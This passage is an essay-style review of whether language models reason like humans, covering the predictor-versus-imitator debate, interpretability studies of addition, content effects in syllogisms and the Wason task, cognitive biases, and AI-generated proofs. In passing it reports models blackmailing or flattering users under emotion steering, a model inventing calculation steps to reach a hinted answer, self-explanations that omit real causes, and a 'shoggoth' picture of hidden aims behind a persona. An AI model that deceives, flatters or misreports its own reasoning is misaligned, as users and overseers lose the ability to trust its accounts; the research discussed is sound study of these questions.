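*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* goes further and argues that human-looking errors are little evidence of human-like thinking. It says they mostly show that the model is about as good at the task as a person who isn't concentrating. One reader suggested testing this by playing a partly predictable sequence to a person as sound and feeding it to an untrained network as tokens. If both then made errors on the same parts of the continuation, the likeness couldn't come from copying, because the network would never have seen human writing. In reply, the post's author doubted that any comparison of errors would be convincing without examining the mechanisms behind them.

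That seems too strict for anyone who mainly wants to predict the errors. But the origin of an error affects how long it lasts. An error that comes from too little time may disappear when the model has more time to think, whereas one copied from human writing may survive until later training discourages it. The test works best for arbitrary errors, which no sensible shortcut would produce.

### Predictor or imitator?

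Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that training on human text gives little reason to expect human thinking. He mainly disputes the idea that a system trained on human text can never become more intelligent than the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, the internet may contain a list of phrases, each preceded by its hash, a scrambled string that is easy to compute from the phrase but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone with a computer could have made the list, but predicting each phrase from its hash would require breaking the hash function. Similarly, the results section of a paper records what happened in a laboratory, so predicting it means predicting how the experiment turned out.

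Yudkowsky treats human errors the same way. A person makes a mistake without trying to, but a predictor has to model that person well enough to predict which mistake they will make. He concludes that predicting everyone's writing is a different and harder task than being human, and that it would be surprising if a system trained to do it ended up thinking like a human.

Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, replied the next day that the comparison of difficulty doesn't work. Brains also learn partly by prediction, in their case of sensory input, and with unlimited resources that task would be about as hard as predicting the internet. His example was a friend who had helped analyse data from the Large Hadron Collider, which required a good mental model of huge numbers of particle collisions. Kulveit thinks the real differences are in the data, the system's design and its limits. No real system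 can predict everything, so it has to use its computation where it helps most.

Kulveit argues that random errors are rarely worth the effort of predicting exactly, but that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that causes it. For example, a child might always subtract the smaller digit in a column from the larger, and so write 52 − 38 = 26. A network could memorise the child's answer to every possible subtraction, but learning the child's rule would take far less space.

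Kulveit's argument is a good reason to expect a strong predictor to contain many human ways of reasoning, including bad ones, but it doesn't show that the predictor uses them by default. A network that applies the child's rule when it predicts the child's homework may subtract correctly everywhere else. A system with computation to spare could also predict the error by a longer procedure that no human uses, a possibility Kulveit allows for.

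Paul Christiano, who also works on AI alignment, agreed that models are predictors and that in the limit they would probably think very differently from humans. But he had already asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say or *by* predicting it. Suppose someone wants to know how a news story will turn out. They could have the model predict the outcome directly, or have it predict what a person would write while reasoning through the story step by step, and use that person's conclusion. If the written reasoning gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from copying human steps, which work for the model for the same reasons they work for people.

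In 2023, Christiano thought that each approach had advantages, but that imitating human steps was generally the better way to apply models to economically important work. He expected that a sufficiently powerful predictor would not need those steps, though he thought AI would probably transform the world well before such a predictor existed. His question has become more important since then because reasoning models do much of their work in written steps. At first these steps resemble what a person might write when working through a problem, but reinforcement learning can change them.

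Christiano also doubted that we can infer much about a system from the difficulty of a task it does imperfectly. In his example, two people play rock, paper, scissors, and each can see the other's move in advance, but only in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the games takes no special ability. A language model that predicts text imperfectly might likewise lack the superhuman abilities that perfect prediction would need.

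Readers returned to the dispute in later reviews of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One defender took the claim about difficulty to mean only that the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level, and Yudkowsky endorsed a similar reading. On that reading, the claim is right, and it refutes the idea that human text sets a ceiling on ability. But it doesn't show how a model will think. One reviewer remarked that if the question is whether models will think differently from people, it matters more that the task is different than that it is harder.

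A difference in task may not settle the issue either. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. A monk can even use such a brain to choose celibacy. Similarly, we can infer little about what a model does when it works on a problem from the fact that training shaped it to predict tokens. This is a fair answer both to people who say that a predictor can't really reason and to those who infer from the training task alone that it must reason in an alien way.

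### The actress and the drunks

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in 2025, in online material accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar. She might become very good at acting drunk, but nobody would expect her to become drunk from learning this. Even if someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would not make her drunk, because being drunk would make her confuse one customer with another and predict them less accurately.

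Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether a language model might predict an angry person's behavior the way people often do, by imagining being angry and perhaps becoming a little angry. They argue that this works for people because they have the same kind of brain, so each can use their own as a template for the other's, whereas a language model starts without such a template and has to learn about anger from scratch. They add that even when a predictor does simulate somebody internally, the simulation doesn't usually take over the predictor.

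The reply shows that a model lacks the human shortcut at the start of training, but the model may develop one by the end. Training builds whatever structures improve the predictions, and these could include something that affects behaviour much as anger does.

Drunkenness also differs from inference because an actress can slur her words while sober. But if her character has to add 36 and 59 correctly on stage, and nobody has given her the answer, she has to do the addition herself to get 95. Similarly, a model that predicts the last line of a valid proof it has never seen needs some way of finding out what follows from the earlier lines.

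The actress can portray bad inferences without adopting them. She might convincingly play a gambler who believes that red is due after five blacks in a row, while knowing that earlier spins don't affect the next one. The analogy is therefore poor for rules that lead to correct answers, but much better for human errors, priors and susceptibilities, which a model can represent as facts about other people.

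However, the actress can leave her role after the play, whereas users only ever deal with a language model in some role. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, arguing that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that character believed that red was due, an AI system with access to a betting account might bet on red, even though the network could also have predicted the wheel's odds correctly.

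Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and describe two opposed pictures of what lies behind the Assistant character. In one, the network is a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, that has its own aims and wears the Assistant as a mask. In the other, the network is something like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no aims of its own. If the second picture is right, the best way to predict how the system will respond to an argument is to ask how a character like the Assistant would respond. If the first is right, this would work only as long as the shoggoth had reason to keep playing the Assistant.

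Some mistakes that models make don't resemble those of any human character. Models have ranked 9.11 above 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, worked out that it did, answered no, then apologised and said yes. Marks and colleagues compare such cases to a novelist who doesn't know when water boils and so writes a scientist who gets it wrong. This explanation is plausible in each case, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any unhuman mistake could count as poor writing by the network. It also means that a human-like character doesn't guarantee human-like reasoning, since the network still has to carry out the reasoning.

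*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence about moods. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the network's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions, which left a pattern characteristic of that emotion. The patterns also appeared when nobody named an emotion. For instance, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the patterns changed as the researchers varied the dose from safe to dangerous.

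The researchers then listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the two in every possible pair. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Artificially strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. The patterns also affected how often the model used blackmail or flattered its users.

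These results partly support Yudkowsky and Soares. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting emotional state in the network's activity, and the patterns seemed to follow whichever emotion was relevant to the passage. But the network used the same patterns to represent emotions in stories and to make the Assistant's choices. In terms of the analogy, the actress stays sober, but what she knows about drunks also influences what she does. The experiments were about emotions rather than standards of inference, but they make it harder to assume that what a model learns about human psychology will affect only its predictions about people.

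### Looking inside the network

Addition is useful for comparing how people and models reason because everyone agrees on the answer and schools teach a standard method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024, adds 36 and 59 without writing out intermediate steps. They built an approximate copy of the network from 30 million features, components that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 6, and traced which features influenced which others. To check their explanations, they suppressed or swapped features in the original model and observed how its answers changed.

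The model used two paths at once. One estimated the total by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave a sum near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using what was in effect a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. People also know by heart what 6 and 9 make, but schools do not teach them to combine that fact with a rough estimate of the total.

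When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They also traced the sum in this longer conversation and found the same two paths as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by simulating the explanations people write, but had to learn to calculate them internally without such guidance.

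The shared-error test works well on the false explanation. A learner that had never read a human account of addition would have no reason to mention carrying the 1, so the explanation almost certainly came from human writing. The correct answer doesn't help us choose between the routes. In a single exchange, the model gave a human explanation for a sum it had done in a partly nonhuman way.

The model also used this method outside simple sums. The feature for adding 6 and 9 became active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the minute at which a measurement would end. It also became active in academic references. To predict the publication year of volume 36 of one journal, the model in effect added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995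 to 1998. The model had learned something general about addition and used it where addition was needed, which is a large part of sharing the norm.

Researchers still disagree about how orderly such methods are. *Addition in Four Movements* describes two camps. One finds proper algorithms inside models, and the other finds a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that together happen to give the right answer. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for each digit position, which fits the last-digit path in Claude.

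The clearest algorithm comes from a much smaller network, which learned only modular addition, where numbers wrap around as the hours do on a clock. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the network represents each number as a point on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 corresponds to 270° and 5 to 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn and 60° more, so the answer is 2. The network has no protractor, so it works with sines and cosines and uses the school formula

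cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

together with the matching formula for sines. It does this on several circles at once, each turning at a different speed. Nobody showed the network how people add, and it still learned to add correctly. This is convergence in nearly pure form, with a shared rule and a method that few people would use.

Ordinary language models contain related structures. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found that models' internal representations of numbers have patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. These patterns appeared in every language-trained model they examined, including models with very different designs, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text.

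Fu and colleagues then tested whether the patterns were usable. They trained a simple classifier to work out a number's remainder after division from the network's representation of that number, and scored it on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For division by 10, the classifier scored 85 with a transformer, the design behind most current language models. With an LSTM, an older design, it did no better than guessing, although the LSTM had learned from the same text and its pattern was stronger. In another experiment, they replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random, keeping the overall frequencies the same. A transformer trained on this text still developed the repeating patterns, but the classifier could no longer use them to work out remainders.

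Usable structure emerged both from training on ordinary text and from training on addition alone, provided the numbers were long enough to span several tokens. Fu and colleagues compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately. Their results are a reason for caution about the shared-error test, because systems can develop the same feature without one copying it from the other, and systems that look the same by one measure may differ in what they can do.

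In tasks closer to verbal reasoning, the internal steps sometimes look more familiar. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They found that the model did more than recall a memorised answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to give Austin. When the researchers replaced Texas with California inside the network, the model answered "Sacramento". A person would probably explain the answer through the same intermediate step, although the model also had a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin in parallel.

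In a medical example of weighing evidence, the researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen, and asked the model what other symptom to check for. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active even though nobody had mentioned it, and the model proposed asking about disturbed vision. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model tended to ask instead about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem, another diagnosis it had represented internally. A doctor would reason in roughly the same way. In a different case, about a man with signs of heart failure, the researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing diagnoses at all.

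These examples show that one model can contain both human-like and unhuman methods, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often models reason in human steps. Lindsey and colleagues chose them because their method worked, and they report that it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it revealed a small fraction of what the network was doing. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also two years old and much weaker than current systems.

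Anthropic also found that when researchers gave Claude a difficult calculation and a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and made up steps that would lead there. Students do this too, and Claude may have picked it up from people's writing. But raters who like it when a model agrees with them could also have encouraged it. Or Claude may have learned that hints are usually right, a pattern that would help any predictor. The shared-error test can't distinguish these explanations here, because relying on a hint is often a sensible way to get the correct answer.

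The made-up steps and the story about carrying the 1 show why it is hard to learn a model's inferential norms by asking it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites several studies in which models' explanations systematically left out the factors that determined their decisions. Even a correct self-description can be uninformative. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may correctly call itself a transformer because it was trained to say so, without any access to its own design.

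Newer experiments show that models' reports about themselves are sometimes informative. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a network and tested whether the model could report it. It sometimes could, but not consistently. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring a report to match the model's behaviour and share an internal cause with it. Its experiments found evidence of such shared causes. The researchers also trained Qwen3 models of several sizes on a decision task, and only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to regain the moderate accuracy its self-reports had at the start.

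A model's explanation that it accepted an argument because of a certain premise is weak evidence that the premise led it to accept the conclusion. A better check is to remove the premise, or replace it with a false one, and see whether the model still accepts the conclusion.

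## Do language models follow human logic, errors included?

An argument's validity depends on its form, so changing its subject should make no difference. For decades, psychologists have tested how closely people follow logic by changing the subject of a problem, keeping its form and comparing the answers. People's answers do change, and this content effect appears reliably across many kinds of reasoning tasks. Researchers can give language models the same problems and see whether they make errors on the same ones.

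### Whales, roses and four cards

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give two examples in which validity conflicts with common sense:

- All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.
- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

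The argument about whales is valid, and its conclusion is false only because its first premise is false. The argument about roses is invalid, even though its premises and conclusion are true, because needing water does not make something a flower. By the same reasoning, mice would be insects, since all insects need oxygen and so do mice.

People often accept arguments like the one about roses and sometimes reject arguments like the one about whales. In a 1983 experiment described in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), participants accepted about 90% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

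The other standard test is the Wason selection task, devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. Participants must decide which cards to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The right answer is D and 7, because a 7 with a D behind it would break the rule. Turning over the 3 is pointless, since the rule allows any letter behind it. Most people pick the D, but they are much more likely to add the 3 than the 7. Under 10% choose the right pair, according to Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Even academic mathematicians have got abstract versions right less than half the time.

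The task becomes much easier when the cards represent people in a bar. The cards now show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Many more participants see that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same.

### The first comparison with people

Lampinen and colleagues first posted their study in 2022 and added human participants the following year. They wrote new problems, so that models could not repeat memorized answers to published ones, and tested five models of the time, including Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They also recruited 625 people in Britain, and later another 360, who could earn a bonus for solving the card task.

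The easiest of the three tasks was to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". People and models mostly chose correctly, and odd premises did not reliably affect their accuracy. Syllogisms like those about whales and roses were harder, and both the human participants and every model did better on them when logic and belief agreed.

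The card task was the hardest. Everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess had a one in six chance of being right. Overall, the human participants did no better than chance. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance, but only with realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than the people. On realistic rules, the advantage was statistically reliable for three of the five models and close to reliable for the other two.

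Lampinen and colleagues also compared people and models on individual problems, which is a stricter test than comparing averages. Some syllogisms are harder than others even when they are equally consistent with what people believe, and models tended to get the same ones wrong as people did. On the first two tasks, the models were also less confident about problems that people took longer to answer. The similarity therefore went beyond a general preference for believable conclusions.

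Models and people also differed in their errors on the card task. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentions, such as D and 3. Models made this mistake less often but were more likely to choose a card like the F, which has no bearing on the rule. The exact pattern of the models' errors depended somewhat on how the researchers scored their answers.

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for this similarity. Models may have copied people's bad inferences from the text they learned from. Or people and models may both have learned that believable conclusions are usually true, which makes believability a useful shortcut. For example, someone who accepts the argument about roses still ends up with a true belief, even though the reasoning is bad.

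### Errors that belief cannot explain

People also make characteristic mistakes when the conclusion is neither believable nor unbelievable. When told that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists, but an artist could be a chemist who isn't a baker. The valid conclusion is that some chemists, namely the bakers, are not artists. Only 3% of participants in one large experiment drew this conclusion.

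Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, compared that experiment's data, from 139 people, with the answers of four sizes of PaLM 2 to the same 64 types of syllogism. Their syllogisms used groups with no obvious connection to one another, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers. On the 27 types that have a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about three-quarters of the time. The types that were hard for the models were also hard for people, and the three mistakes that people made most consistently also stood out in the models' answers. For both people and models, the order of the groups in the premises affected their order in the conclusion.

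The models differed most from people on the other 37 types, where the right answer is "nothing follows". People are reluctant to give this answer, and the models almost never gave it. This was partly because they were told to think step by step, since they did give the answer when Eisape and colleagues asked in another way.

Some researchers have tried to predict such mistakes from the erotetic theory of reasoning. According to this theory, people treat information as a question with several possible answers and drop the answers that don't match what they learn next. For example, people are told that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. They are then told that Sally has a king, and asked whether Mary has an ace. About 60% say yes. Sally's king fits the first possibility, so they drop the second, although nothing has ruled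 it out.

*Humans in Humans Out* (2023) tested OpenAI's models on 61 problems connected with this theory. The proportion of human-like fallacies rose from 18% with GPT-3 to 34% with GPT-4. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) followed this up by testing 38 models on 383 computer-generated problems that the theory predicts people will get wrong. It measured a model's strength by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses. In stronger models, a larger share of the wrong answers were the ones the theory predicts, though the correlation was modest (0.36).

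The mixture of errors changed with model strength, but the number of correct answers was unrelated to strength, and the total number of predicted fallacies was not reliably related to it either. Richardson and colleagues also reversed the order of the premises, which makes no logical difference but often prevents the fallacy in people. The reversal also prevented many fallacies in most of the models, including half of those made by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The theory therefore partly describes how models go wrong, as well as how often. But dropping possibilities too early saves effort, so a reasoner with limited resources might do it without having learned it from anyone.

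### Newer models

The best models now make very few mistakes on simple syllogisms. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, some about familiar things and some about invented ones such as "blargs" and "zimons". Four models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were right at least 97% of the time even when logic conflicted with belief, and their scores were less than two percentage points higher when the two agreed. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, scored 82.0% when they agreed and only 35.2% when they conflicted.

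Much of that gap probably comes from an uneven mix of valid and invalid problems rather than from a content effect. Poddar and colleagues grouped conclusions about invented things with the unbelievable ones, so "invalid" was the right answer to 64 of the 82 problems where logic and belief agreed, but to only 20 of the 78 where they conflicted. A program that always answered "invalid" would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, an apparent bias of 52 points, even though it ignored the content. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. The results for the best models are more reliable because they made so few mistakes of any kind.

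Familiar content still made a large difference on the card task. Abe and colleagues compared rules about what people must or must not do, such as a nurse having to wear gloves if there is spilled blood, with arbitrary rules about numbers and letters. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 98.8% of the problems about obligations and prohibitions but only 60.0% of the arbitrary ones. For gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI reasoning model that anyone can download, the figures were 100% and 70%. Both models are weaker than the best systems of late 2026 but far better at the task than most people, and like people, they still do better when the rules are about obligations and prohibitions.

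The models' errors are less human than this suggests. People tend to choose whichever cards the rule mentions, even when the rule contains a "not". Under the rule "if a card has an odd number on one side, it does not have a capital letter on the other", they still pick the 7 and the D, which is correct here. Abe and colleagues found the same preference in models that answer without extended reasoning. But when the reasoning models chose wrong cards under arbitrary rules, they tended to pick cards that the rule did *not* mention.

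### Content effects without human text

A network that has never seen human writing cannot have copied a content effect from people. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, trained small networks only on ordering problems, such as working out that A outranks C because A outranks B and B outranks C. One order came up very often in training, much as the real sizes of common objects do in ordinary text. The researchers then gave the networks statements that reversed this order and asked what followed from them.

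When the networks had to answer at once, they mostly followed the familiar order and were wrong more than half the time. When they could write out intermediate steps, they increasingly gave the answer the statements implied, and they needed more steps for items further apart.

Russin and colleagues found that both people and language models were generally less accurate when the statements they reasoned from contradicted what they knew. They gave 99 people eight statements comparing the weights of nine animals. The statements were true for half the group and shuffled for the rest. People made more mistakes with the shuffled statements, especially when the right answer contradicted what they knew about the animals. The researchers also tested 110 combinations of a language model and a subject, such as the populations of American states. In 81 of them, the model's immediate answers were more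 accurate when the statements matched reality than when they reversed it. In 98, accuracy on the reversed statements improved as the model did more reasoning.

These results weaken the case for inheritance. Suppose again that a human-like error has a probability of 0.6 under inheritance. If its probability without human data is 0.5 rather than 0.1, observing it multiplies the odds of inheritance by only 1.2 instead of six. The experiment does not rule out copying, and it was somewhat artificial, since the researchers chose the frequent order and taught the networks to reason in steps. Human writing also affects which conclusions a language model treats as believable, whatever the origin of its tendency to rely on believability. For example, models learn from human writing that whales don't walk.

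To find the mechanism, Russin and colleagues erased the small networks' internal record of each item's place in the familiar order. The bias disappeared, but the networks could still reason step by step. When the researchers disabled the components that read the statements, step-by-step reasoning suffered, but memory for the familiar order survived. Qwen3-32B responded similarly to both changes. On this account, content effects arise when what a system remembers competes with what it works out, and working through the steps lets the worked-out answer override the remembered one.

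Reasoning step by step does not always overcome belief bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models told to judge syllogisms step by step frequently showed the same belief bias as in their immediate answers. They wrote steps that looked logical but ended up defending the believable verdict. Perhaps step-by-step reasoning helps more with ordering problems because each step only involves looking up one more statement, whereas judging validity leaves more room for a bad argument. Similarly, belief bias in people gets worse when they have to hurry, but it also appears when they take their time and reason aloud.

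### Does more thinking remove other biases?

People get logic puzzles wrong, and they also show biases in estimates and choices. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested whether models show six of these biases and whether thinking for longer reduces them. The test used 30 short management scenarios, five for each bias. Each scenario came in two versions that differed only in a detail that should not affect the decision, such as an irrelevant number.

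The seven models came from four families: Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a sibling that answers directly or, in GPT-5.1's case, with the same model after switching its reasoning off. The models chose answers from a numbered scale, and the bias score for a scenario was

*s* = *k* × (average answer with the irrelevant feature − average answer without it) ÷ (number of options − 1)

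Here *k* is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction expected of people. On a scale of 11 options, a score of 0.1 is a shift of one option.

Reasoning models were no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts. Their answers shifted by 0.031 more on average, ignoring direction, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Bias also did not reliably fall as models reasoned more. However, none of them reasoned for very long. Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 on average and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 620, so the result is weak evidence about a system that works on a decision for hours.

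The direction of the shifts was more surprising:

| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score | How firm the result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Move an estimate towards a number they have just seen | +0.163 | Reliable |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses | −0.336 | Reliable |
| Loss aversion | Give a loss more weight than an equal gain | −0.586 | Negative in all seven models, but scenarios varied widely |
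| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already think | −0.139 | Negative in all seven models, but not reliable across scenarios |
| Escalation of commitment | Put more into a failing project because they have already invested in it | −0.070 | Negative in all seven models, but not reliable across scenarios |
| Availability | Think something likelier when examples come easily to mind | −0.035 | No consistent effect |

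Only anchoring affected the models the way it affects people. Framing affected them strongly, but in the opposite direction. Such a model is still biased by wording, but anyone who expected it to make the human mistake would predict the wrong answer.

Kraishan suggests that training models to give rational-sounding answers may have made them overcorrect. All seven models answered the same five scenarios for each bias, so a peculiarity of the scenarios could also have pushed every model the same way. Kraishan took the direction of human bias from earlier research rather than testing people on these scenarios. An earlier, larger study using the same collection of scenarios did find human-like biases in older models. Anchoring is the firmest point of agreement, and many learners might develop this bias on their own, since a number in a question is often relevant to the answer.

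Telling the models to repeat every number in the scenario before answering reduced anchoring slightly in all five scenarios, but five are too few to be sure of the effect. Training can do more to reduce some other influences. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, used reinforcement learning to make small models less likely to accept a wrong answer from a majority or an expert.

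### Mistakes people don't make

Language models also fail in ways that would be very odd in a person. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey many of these failures in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. One is interference from old information. Suppose a nurse's notes record a patient's temperature twenty times during the day, and someone asks for the latest reading. A person would look at the last entry. The earlier readings are far more likely to interfere with a language model's answer than with a person's.

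Counting is another weak point, and the survey reports that reasoning models have trouble with it too. This is partly because a model receives text as tokens, so unlike a child who can read, it does not directly see the letters it has to count.

Song and colleagues link both failures to the design of current models, so the failures will probably persist in some form. But their evidence comes from models from 2025 and earlier, and the newest models may fail much less often.

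The "reversal curse" is the clearest case of a failure that comes from the training method. A model trained on text stating that the mayor of a certain town is Ana Ruiz may fail to answer which town Ana Ruiz is mayor of. These models learn to predict later words from earlier ones, so training teaches the connection in only one direction. BERT, an older language model that learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, does not have this problem. It also learned from human writing, so the writing cannot be the cause.

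### Proofs that pass human checks

AI systems' successes are the best evidence that they share human standards of deduction. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a proof of about 17 million lines, written in the programming language Lean. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and announced the next day that it had full confidence in the proof.

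Two months earlier, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. It produced a 166-page paper and Lean code. The mathematicians interviewed in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct.

The kernel would have rejected either proof over a single invalid step. Luck is unlikely to explain so many correct steps, and producing them goes well beyond reciting rules of logic or solving textbook exercises. At least when proving something, these systems can apply the same deductive standards as mathematicians.

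But that agreement is partly due to people, who designed Lean, chose its axioms and decided that only proofs that pass its checks would count. A system with looser standards could also produce a valid proof if it made enough attempts and kept only what the checker accepted. A finished proof is therefore better evidence of what the AI and the checker can do together than of how the AI reasons without a checker. Developers can also reward a system during training when the checker accepts its proofs, which would teach it to follow the checker's rules whether or not it had learned them from human writing.

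Systems could also converge on valid logic without inheriting it from humans, because rewards for right answers discourage invalid rules. Valid proofs, like other correct inferences, therefore do little to show whether a system inherited its logic.

Cases where people disagree about logic would be more informative. Most mathematicians accept that every statement is either true or false, even if nobody can find out which. A minority, the constructivists, do not allow proofs to rely on this principle. The proof checker Lean can check both kinds of proof. If an AI that had learned without human text or human-designed rewards still came to use the majority's principle, that would be evidence of convergence. Current systems cannot provide this evidence because they were trained on textbooks that use the principle.

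A checker also does not verify that a proof establishes what its readers think it does. In October 2026, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier-Stokes problem did not match the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. Human mathematicians normally formalise the argument they have written down, but a model can evidently follow the same rules of deduction without sharing this habit.

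### Familiar or strange?

Mathematicians have reacted to AI proofs in different ways. In late 2025, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem in algebraic geometry. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, he found the solution elegant and was surprised that it used techniques from another part of the field instead of the usual ones, though an inventive colleague might have had the same idea.

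Language models could write in a familiar human style even when their logic was wrong. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, said that bad mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing badly and emphasising the wrong things. He said AI had "broken that signal", since its arguments looked convincing whether or not they were right. The models had presumably learned from human papers how a good proof sounds, which is easier than learning to produce one.

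By the autumn of 2026, mathematicians were making nearly the opposite complaint, that AI's work was hard for humans to understand. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the Navier-Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper was "not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting to be useful to the field. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 further papers, which Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes as a deluge.

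Human proofs can also be very hard to read, so difficulty alone does not show that the reasoning behind these papers was alien. But mathematicians expect a proof to do more than establish that a theorem is true. They also want it to bring out the main idea, explain why the obvious approach fails and give them methods they can use elsewhere. A system can violate all three of these norms without making a mistake that Lean would detect.

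Rewriting the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis by hand is unlikely to help, because the proof is far too long for anyone to read. Mathematicians who accept it do so because they trust Lean, which checked it, and nobody yet knows whether they would find the argument itself convincing.

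## Do language models start from human assumptions?

A model that shares human logic may not share human priors. Priors are harder to compare than logic because neither people nor models can reliably report them, but they affect answers. For example, someone who has never thought about how long Pharaohs reigned can still guess. Psychologists therefore infer people's priors from their answers, and researchers have tried the same with language models.

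### Recovering a prior from a chain of guesses

The main method, iterated learning, began as a way to study how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. A learner sees some evidence and guesses what produced it. The researcher generates new evidence as if that guess were true and shows it to the next learner, and the process repeats. The next learner may be the same person or model, with no record of the earlier round.

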